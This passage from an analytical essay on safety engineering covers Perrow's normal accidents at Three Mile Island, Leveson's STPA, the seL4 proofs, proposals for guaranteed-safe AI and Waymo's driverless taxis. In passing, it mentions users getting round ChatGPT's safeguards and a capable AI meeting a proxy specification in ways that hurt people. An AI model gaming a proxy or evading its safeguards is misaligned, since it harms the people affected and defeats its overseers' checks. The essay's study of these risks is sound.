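Pressure cannot be the whole explanation either. Every airliner programme is under pressure to save money, including those that produced the excellent safety record of the past decade. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also its normal practice, with the FAA's approval. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that the methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They found that Boeing's design started the sequence of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

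The best explanation for the two crashes is that Boeing left an ordinary analysis unfinished, and commercial pressure is a likely reason. This fits the view that disasters mostly come from known risks that people failed to address. Complexity made the omission easier to overlook, but the crashes are weak evidence that airliners have become too complex for safety engineering. They are much stronger evidence that the results of safety engineering depend on what engineers assume about the machine's users, and that a company can have reasons not to examine those assumptions closely.

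## Three Mile Island and the claim that complex plants must have accidents

Boeing's engineers could have found the danger in MCAS with methods they already used. Charles Perrow believed that for some machines no amount of analysis is enough to prevent accidents, and that nuclear power stations are the clearest case. If he was right, the safety of airliners gives us little reason to be confident that other complex technology can be made safe. He based his theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in which much of a reactor's core melted.

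### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

A reactor of this kind heats water under high pressure. The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. Above all, the operators must keep the core covered with water, because the fuel still produces heat after the reactor shuts down.

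Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The probable cause was water leaking through a faulty valve into a compressed-air system, which had happened at least twice before. The coolant heated up and expanded, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Emergency pumps started, but valves on both their pipes were shut, so no water got through for eight minutes. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were shut. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

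The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and coolant poured out. A light on the panel indicated that the electric power to the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light was a proxy for the valve's position, and it became misleading when the valve jammed.

The operators judged how much water was in the reactor from the level in the pressuriser. That level was rising, partly because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the pressuriser. When emergency pumps began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute, the operators feared that the whole system would fill with water, which they had been trained to prevent. They turned off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said that he would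 have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

The temperature of the pipe beyond the relief valve was a better clue. It reached 285 °F, and one procedure gave 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, readings near 200 °F had become normal, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the relief valve's brief opening. More than an hour into the accident, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators again followed their training and switched them off.

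At 6.22 somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow credits a new arrival with the idea, but one operator testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Nearly another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency injection back up. Over half the core melted. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

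### Perrow's argument

Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and published his own account in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from around 2001, he counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but they could not handle all four together. He attributed this to two properties of the plant, which he called interactive complexity and tight coupling.

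Interactive complexity means that separate failures can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and that operators cannot see or understand in time. *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999) gives the example of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. The tank affected the engine room only because the two were close together, not because anyone had designed a connection between them.

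Perrow calls an interaction linear if it happens in an expected and visible order. He notes that building fighter planes is complicated, but the work is mostly linear. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear.

Tight coupling means that a process has no slack. Its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, nobody can pause it, and the only substitutes available are those the designers provided. Perrow arranges systems by both properties:

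| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, people understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

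Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable depends on both properties. Anything in a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and its operators. In a complex plant, some of these failures will eventually combine in a way no designer foresaw. No safeguard or drill covers the combination, so the operators at first misunderstand what is happening. If the plant is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before they can correct their mistake. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, and he stresses that they may still be rare. Where such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he wants society to redesign the system, shrink it or give it up.

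### Extra safeguards and the question of who decides

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding spares and alarms. Perrow warns that each addition can fail and interact with the rest of the system. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that engineers were adding complexity to prevent failures with a shared cause, and were producing more of them as a result. Perrow also points out that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster.

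Whether an addition makes a plant safer depends on how much risk it removes and how much it adds. Suppose a pump fails once in every 1,000 times that operators need it. Two independent pumps would both fail once in a million times. Even if a fault in the equipment joining them disables both once in 100,000 times, the pair is still about ninety times more reliable than one pump. Extra alarms are harder to justify this way, because the same operators have to divide their attention among them.

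Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion and everyone has to follow responses set by people who can see the whole system. But interactive complexity calls for local control, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A nuclear plant needs both at once. The crew at Three Mile Island followed their training when they cut back the water, which was the wrong thing to do. Perrow found no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

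### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow by studying organisations that did dangerous work at speed and rarely had a serious accident. They chose two American aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the power operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, and later added that company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) grant in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that Perrow's idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in theory and experience.

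An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but Rochlin and colleagues found its daily work surprisingly flexible. *Organizing for Reliability*, a retrospective on the research, reports that the best of these organisations had different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods. This directly answers Perrow's conflict over control, because an organisation that can't be centralised and decentralised at once may be able to switch between the two. Air traffic controllers trained continually and rehearsed alternative scenarios, and managers watched over their work at busy times. Later research adds that these organisations value maintenance, treat small irregularities as warnings, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find a culprit.

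The Berkeley group could not show that these habits produced the good records. It had chosen organisations for their good records, and it would have needed to compare them with others that had the same habits and failed. A clean record is also weak evidence about very rare accidents. If a reactor core melts on average once in 5,000 years of operation, a plant with two reactors has a 99.6% chance of running for ten years without a meltdown, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has a 96% chance.

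A reliable culture can also break down within hours. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safer anaesthesia, gives the example of the submarine *Greeneville*, where two crewmen did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required it. In air traffic control, one of the original cases, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between high-reliability theory and practice. Perrow adds that Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, compared both theories with what had happened and found that high-reliability theory fell short.

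### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objects that both camps treat safety as if it were reliability. A system can do harm while every part works as specified, and a part can fail without hurting anyone. The camps also disagree about whether adding controls reduces risk or just adds complexity. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports Leveson's answer that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Better still, they can redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise, which lowers both risk and complexity.

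Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), represents a system as layers of controllers, which may be people, programs, companies or regulators. Each controller acts on something below it, receives feedback, and chooses its next action using an internal picture of the process. In this model, accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not a part has broken.

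STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the model before anything has gone wrong. For Three Mile Island its four steps might have gone like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is harm from a radioactive release, and the hazard is a core that water no longer covers.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The operators control the injection pumps. Their feedback includes the pressure, the pressuriser level and the light for the relief valve.
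3. **List the unsafe control actions.** An action may be unsafe if a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too briefly. Cutting the injection while coolant is escaping is one.
4. **Work out how each could come about.** The valve sticks, the light shows only that its power is off, steam pushes up the pressuriser level, and the operators conclude that there is too much water.

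The analysts would then require instruments that measure the valve's actual position and the water in the core. They would not need to estimate how often the valve sticks, the kind of probability Leveson thinks is unknowable. But they would have needed to realize that steam could make the instruments misleading, a possibility Perrow says the plant's designers had not conceived of. STPA can only show analysts where to look for such problems.

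### Known hazards

The designers in Perrow's account were surprised, but Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that famous disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They think people mostly knew about the hazards but had social, political or economic reasons not to act. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and the submarine later sank.

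Three Mile Island fits this view better than Perrow's account suggests. The leak into the air system and the hot pipe were both old problems. Even the combination had happened before, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency water as the pressuriser level rose. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could be much worse at another plant, but no warning reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

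Still, Kroll and colleagues choose their cases from among disasters, and large organisations have many warnings on file that no disaster followed. Perrow similarly criticises accident investigators for blaming conditions A and B without looking for plants that had both and no accident. Kroll and colleagues also describe Chernobyl both as a product of haste and ignored design flaws and as an unforeseen interaction among working parts. Both descriptions can be true if nobody foresaw the interaction but anyone who looked could have, and this is probably true of many of these disasters.

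They argue that AI is no exception to these lessons. Their most useful example is a model that allocated extra care to patients in the United States, using the cost of their past care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't see that the proxy was causing it.

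Kroll and colleagues cite the engineers who keep large internet services running as a precedent for doing better. These engineers get managers to agree in advance how much downtime is acceptable and to delay new features when a service exceeds it. This works because the company decides before anyone is in a hurry. But a company can survive an hour's outage and learn from it. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss hypothetical future AI, so their remedy of acting on known hazards doesn't answer Byrnes's worry about machines that meet conditions nobody has tested.

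### Nuclear power since 1979

The world has had around 400 power reactors for most of the time since Three Mile Island, or roughly 18,000 reactor-years in total. Two accidents destroyed reactor cores in that time: Chernobyl in 1986, which destroyed one, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, which destroyed three. That is one accident per 9,000 reactor-years, or about one every 22 years with 400 reactors running. Two accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from one per 2,500 reactor-years to one per 75,000.

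Severe nuclear accidents kept happening, but they may not support Perrow's claim. He does not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, and groups it with Challenger and the gas leak at Bhopal as cases where people made large and avoidable mistakes. He wrote this before Fukushima, where a tsunami cut off the power for cooling several reactors at once, which looks more like one shared cause than a baffling combination of small failures. By his definition, nuclear power may not have had a catastrophic normal accident since 1979, and the accidents he considers preventable have done far more damage than the ones he considers inevitable.

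It is hard to say what evidence could refute Perrow's theory. If a plant runs safely for decades, it may still have an accident later. If a disaster involves an obvious blunder, it belongs in a different category. And if a dangerous industry becomes safe, Perrow can reply that it became more linear or more loosely coupled, as he says of air traffic control. Inevitability is also a weak claim. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), which approaches certainty as *t* grows, whether *r* is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The theory does not supply *r*, which is what people need to know about a plant.

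Perrow's forecasts are easier to check. In the encyclopedia entry he wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, and that nuclear accidents seemed bound to increase. Airlines had fewer than one fatal accident a month in 2025, and nuclear power has had one severe accident since he wrote. He conceded that the computer failures of 1 January 2000 stayed isolated and that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

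A better test would score plants for complexity and coupling first and count their accidents afterwards. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker found a workable way to measure both properties in the petroleum industry in 1999, and that their results support his theory. So the two properties may well raise the risk of accidents even if they don't make disaster inevitable. Considering coupling also usefully refines Steinhardt's comparison of neural networks to ecosystems and markets. People have time to think before they act on a chatbot's answer, but not before an AI system that places financial trades by itself has acted.

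### Leveson's method on three AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three cases of AI: a Dutch system that uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should inject, and text-to-image programs that artists use for storyboards. Rismani met the developers of the medical systems, interviewed eight people about the image programs and ran a workshop with fifteen. The researchers produced nine control diagrams, three for each case.

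One hazard was that a clinician using the sepsis alert would misdiagnose a baby. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a baby could die because a clinician trusted a false alert or misunderstood a true one. Drawing the control structure also raised the question of whether doctors were free to ignore the alert. If a hospital requires them to act on it, the program is in effect controlling the doctors, even if it is called decision support. Other hazards came from gaps between teams. The people who build an image model often use data that others collected earlier, and have no way to report problems to them.

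Rismani and colleagues argue that checking a model or dataset by itself would miss such hazards. This is plausible, but they did not run the other methods on the same systems or follow the systems into use to see which hazards mattered. They recommend having several people do the analysis and compare their lists, because the results also depend on the analyst's judgement.

STPA needed changes. Engineers normally apply it to machines whose abilities stay fixed, but retraining can change what an AI system does and make the analysis outdated. Developers could control the data and the design but had little control over what a model learned from them. Kroll and colleagues ask whether STPA's tools must change for systems specified through examples, and warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

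The trouble was greatest with the image programs. For insulin, the main loss is injury or death, which nobody disputes is a loss. For the image programs, the list included loss of creativity and diversity, which two observers could easily judge differently. The possible uses were also so open-ended that "use of the platform" was too vague for the analysts to tell which hazards anyone could control. They therefore narrowed that part of the analysis to making and publishing a particular image, such as one storyboard, which left out almost everything else people do with an image generator. Jackson and Zave made their turnstile manageable in the same way, by narrowing R.

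## The seL4 kernel: how far proof and modular design can go

Rismani and colleagues could analyse an image generator only after narrowing the question to something like one storyboard. Formal verification narrows the question much further. Engineers state in mathematical logic exactly what a program must do, then prove that the program does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. In 2009 an Australian team finished such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel.

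A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among programs, passes messages between them and stops them from interfering with one another. A mistake in the kernel can therefore undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much code as they could out of the kernel, including nearly all the software that operates devices. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly.

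### Matching the code to a specification

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the methods and data structures, and the third level is the C code that runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract specification allows.

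One example is the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires it to search the ready programs in order of priority, and the C code implements that search using lists in memory. At each level the designers made choices that the level above had left open, and the proof shows that those choices obey the higher level's rules. But the proof guarantees only what the specification requires, and a scheduler that always left the processor idle would also satisfy this part of the abstract specification.

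The proof covers every request a program could make, including malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, get stuck in an endless loop or let oversized input spill into neighbouring memory. Ordinary use and testing had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most of these were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

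According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the same kernel. Because both kinds of code come from one project, the difference is good evidence that the proof, and not just careful programming, made the verified code reliable.

The team later proved that seL4 isolates programs from one another. A system's designer writes a policy stating which programs may send messages to which others and whose data each may read or change. If the designer sets the system up correctly, no program can change data unless the policy allows it. A similar proof covers reading other programs' data.

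### The cost of interaction

The original proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort behind it and the later proofs:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specifications | About 0.6 |
| Building general tools for the proof | 9 |
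| Proving that the code matches the abstract specification | 11 |
| Proving that the kernel keeps programs apart | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program against the C code | 2 |

They estimate that another team could write a new kernel and prove its code correct in about eight person-years, now that the tools exist.

The effort a proof takes depends less on the number of lines of code than on how much those lines interact. When the seL4 team added an operation that combined several existing ones, it needed a day to write the code and less than a week to update the proof. Another change affected under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original effort. It invalidated properties of the kernel that the proofs for many other parts relied on, so the team had to prove those parts again.

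Klein and colleagues acknowledge that making the kernel so small left its parts highly dependent on one another. They accepted this so that they could deal with the complexity once, in the kernel, and everyone else could build in modules on top. Proof is therefore still possible when parts interact strongly, but it takes a lot of work, and seL4 was small enough for a team to do that work.

### What the proofs assume

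Every proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about that machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as the model describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- **Hardware management.** The code that manages the processor's caches and memory-address tables is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour in other ways.
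- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and start it in the right state.
- **Virtual memory.** The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but people chose the conditions and could have missed one.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- **Side channels.** The model includes every route by which information could leak. Only the proof about secrecy needs this assumption, and the team knows that it is false, because a program can sometimes learn secrets by timing how long operations take.

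The team also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker has checked this proof correctly. It used to assume that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, made no mistakes, but for some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output.

In Jackson's terms, this list is the kernel's W, the conditions that must hold in the world for the proof to apply. It is unusually short, and most of it concerns a processor and a small amount of code that engineers can inspect and test. It includes nothing about how people behave, because the proof holds whatever the programs above the kernel do.

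### A helicopter with hostile software on board

In 2013 attackers hired by DARPA, a US military research agency, broke into the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer on seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the rebuild and explains the method using a small drone with the same basic design.

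One computer flies the drone, and a second one communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The camera software runs on an ordinary copy of Linux, a large operating system that probably contains security holes. The engineers want the flight computer to receive only genuine commands from the ground station. They can argue for this in four steps:

1. Commands from the second computer reach the flight computer only through one small program, the driver.
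2. The policy lets only one other program, the checker, send commands to the driver.
3. seL4 enforces the policy whatever the other programs do.
4. The checker passes on a command only if a cryptographic test shows that it came from the ground station.

The proof about seL4 supplies the third step. Engineers still have to examine the checker, but the argument doesn't depend on the camera software, so an attacker could control all of it without being able to send the drone a command. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while its camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The testers started with full control of the camera's copy of Linux, to simulate a successful attack on it. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

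This is modular design at its best, because the proof ensures that the boundaries between modules hold, so engineers can leave most of the software unproved. However, the method works only for requirements the boundaries can enforce. The attackers could still send false data from the camera, so the receiving program had to check it. If the helicopter had relied on the camera to detect people in its landing area, isolating the camera software would not have made the landing safe.

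### Where proved systems fail

Systems that contain proved code still have bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that store data across several computers. The developers had proved that their protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent with one another, worked as specified. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it with network faults and disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

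| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program checking the proof crashed, another tool reported success |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |

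Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the three verified protocols, despite more than eight months of work that included looking for them. Four unverified systems had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in a single year. They warn against comparing bug counts, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. Still, protocols are hard to get right, and finding no bugs in three of them suggests that the proofs worked.

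Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the world outside the proof. One server's programmers assumed that it would always receive a whole request at once, and another's assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice. Proving more of the code would help only if the new proofs described the network and the disk correctly.

The missing rule about repeated requests is a different kind of problem, because experts disagreed about whether it was a bug. The server, part of a system called IronFleet, contained code to ignore repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. A bank using the altered server could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since the application using the server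 could filter out repeats. A proof could not settle this disagreement, because it was about what the server ought to guarantee.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want AI systems to come with guarantees of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in AI systems that could do great harm. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, they point out, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose that developers supply three things:

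- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the safety specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is a version of W. The safety specification is closer to R than to Jackson's S, because it can refer to outcomes as well as the machine's behaviour.

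One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose a neural network proposes the car's speed. Under the world model's assumptions, the car detects anyone in its path within 40 metres, starts braking within half a second, and then slows by at least 6 metres per second every second. Under the same assumptions, people who step into the road do so at least 40 metres ahead and don't walk towards the car. The safety specification is that the moving car never hits anyone in its path.

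The verifier checks each speed the network proposes. At *v* metres per second, the car needs at most 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop. At 19 metres per second (68 km/h), that is 9.5 + 30.1 = 39.6 metres, so the verifier accepts that speed and rejects anything much faster. Nobody has to understand the network, because the proof concerns only the speeds it proposes.

The proof no longer applies if somebody steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by describing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the model allows someone to step out 2 metres ahead, the highest safe speed falls to about 10 km/h. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the car much less useful. seL4's designers could let programs do anything without giving up much, because the kernel controls what those programs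 can reach, but a car has no such control over pedestrians.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A machine that takes one step per second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. For a 99% guarantee over that year, ε must be below about one in three billion, or about one modelling error in a century of continuous running, and only evidence about the world can justify a figure that low.

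### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

The world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps, because people can then check the assumptions for mistakes and monitor them while the system runs. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots were.

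Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an AI system could cause a disaster by predicting the effects of one plan well, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers everything the system might do. People must also be able to check the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

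Harm is even harder to state formally. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, which is as hard to define as the requirement that a health assistant harm nobody. Developers could use a measurable proxy, but an AI system that plans well may satisfy the proxy in ways that still hurt people. They could try to learn the specification from human judgements, but many specifications can fit the same judgements, and the learned one is usually impossible to read.

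Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. Engineers can sometimes specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, they can define a collision without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. AI systems could help by proposing and criticising specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Developers can also start with easier problems, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These are sensible steps, but the DNA example works because somebody can list the pathogens, and a dangerous pathogen missing from the list would get through.

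They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should pursue. That is true, but a proof needs a more accurate statement than training does. Developers who train a chatbot with a rough reward signal can watch what it does and adjust the signal. If they prove that it meets a rough specification, the proof guarantees only that it meets the specification, even where the specification differs from what they want.

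The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show how quickly the difficulty grows. For an AI that translates programs between languages, the main specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one. For an AI that diagnoses patients, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment, and the world model includes "a model of the human body". This specification describes what people want from the AI, but it isn't definite enough for a verifier to check.

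### Safeguarded AI and cheaper proofs

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA originally planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA said that leading AI systems had improved so quickly that it would do more good by making the tools broader and more powerful. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose method for building safeguarded AI.

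ARIA now wants its open-source tools to let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster. According to ARIA, it is applying the tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The agency attributes the change to progress in AI, not to the difficulty of specifying harm. But the change moves the programme towards requirements that are easier to state, because many security requirements, like seL4's, concern what happens inside a computer.

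AI systems that write machine-checked proofs reduce the work of verification. A separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. The potential saving is large, since the seL4 team spent about seven months of work writing the formal specifications and 11 years proving that the code met them. If proofs took almost no work, engineers could re-verify a program after every change and also cover the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

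Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with validation, which means checking that a specification is the right one. It may even make gaps in specifications more dangerous. IronFleet's programmers wrote code to ignore repeated requests, although their specification didn't require it. An AI told to produce any program that passes verification might leave that code out.

Fast verification can help find some of these gaps. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification, which reveals useful behaviour that the specification does not require. For one IronFleet function, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to expose the gap, so such searches would be more practical if each check took less time and computing power. But the tool can find a missing requirement only if a programmer has already written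 code for it.

People also have to decide what to do about the gaps they find. A few specialists could settle most of these questions for a kernel in months. But even if proofs took no effort, someone would still have to decide which of an AI assistant's answers about health count as harmful, and find out what readers do with them.

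## Driverless taxis: a learned system with a bounded job

A driverless taxi has a simpler requirement than a health assistant. It should take people where they want to go without hitting anyone, and people can usually agree on whether it hit someone. But neural networks do much of the driving, and the car shares the road with people whose behavior nobody has specified, so engineers can't prove it safe the way the seL4 team proved its kernel correct. They have to limit the taxi's job, collect evidence about its safety and fix what goes wrong.

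### How Waymo limits the job

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 13 areas of the United States. It keeps them inside an operating domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a company says its cars can drive themselves. The car has to handle everything that happens within the domain, including its own breakdowns, but it doesn't drive outside it. This limit removes a great deal from W. For example, engineers need no rules for packed snow if the taxis never operate where it snows.

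California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve each enlargement of Waymo's domain. The company's map of its Northern California domain shows a large area that the DMV added in November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also reviews how Waymo protects passengers, and its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a safety plan for an expanded domain and a new vehicle.

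Many times a second, the car detects what is around it with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predicts what each road user will do, and plans a path. If it can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to staff at a remote centre, who advise it but don't steer.

Waymo tests new software in simulation before releasing it. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because software that never speeds and can't be drunk will avoid most crashes that speeding or drunk drivers start.

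Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, and that the company must also submit "a structured safety case". On the streets Waymo uses, average human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. That much testing can reveal only a system that drives very badly, so most of the confidence in the system's safety has to come from the safety case.

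In its safety case, Waymo mainly argues that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers divide the hazards among the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. Each new software release must meet acceptance criteria before it goes on the road.

### From separate modules to joint training

Waymo's early software followed the modular pattern closely. One program found and labelled objects, another predicted their movements, and a third chose the path. Engineers could test each one alone, for example by comparing predicted movements with actual ones. But each program in this design passes on only what its designers thought the next one would need. If the first program reports only that a pedestrian is standing still 12 metres ahead, the second cannot take into account that she is looking over her shoulder for a gap in the traffic.

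Training the stages jointly removes this bottleneck, because a badly chosen path leads to adjustments in every stage that contributed to it. In 2024 Waymo published a research model called EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, that plans a path directly from camera images. It could handle only a few frames of video and used neither radar nor lidar, so it was not ready to run a taxi.

In December 2025 Waymo described the design its taxis use. A large model, trained end to end, has a fast part that merges the sensor data and a slower part that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Smaller models trained to imitate the large one run in the car. Waymo deliberately kept some of the old structure. The system still produces lists of objects and road features that engineers can read, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

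This layer is a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and its value depends on how independent it is. If it relies on the same detections as the planner, it can't reject a path through a pedestrian who is missing from those detections. Joint training also makes changes harder to contain, because improving one stage alters the information that other stages receive.

### How many miles would be enough?

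Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, but a taxi has a much easier target than an airliner: it has to do better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, calculated how much driving even this would take. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *R* be the chance that a car drives a given mile without a death, and *n* the number of miles driven without one. The confidence *C* that the cars are at least that safe is then

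C = 1 − R^*n*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

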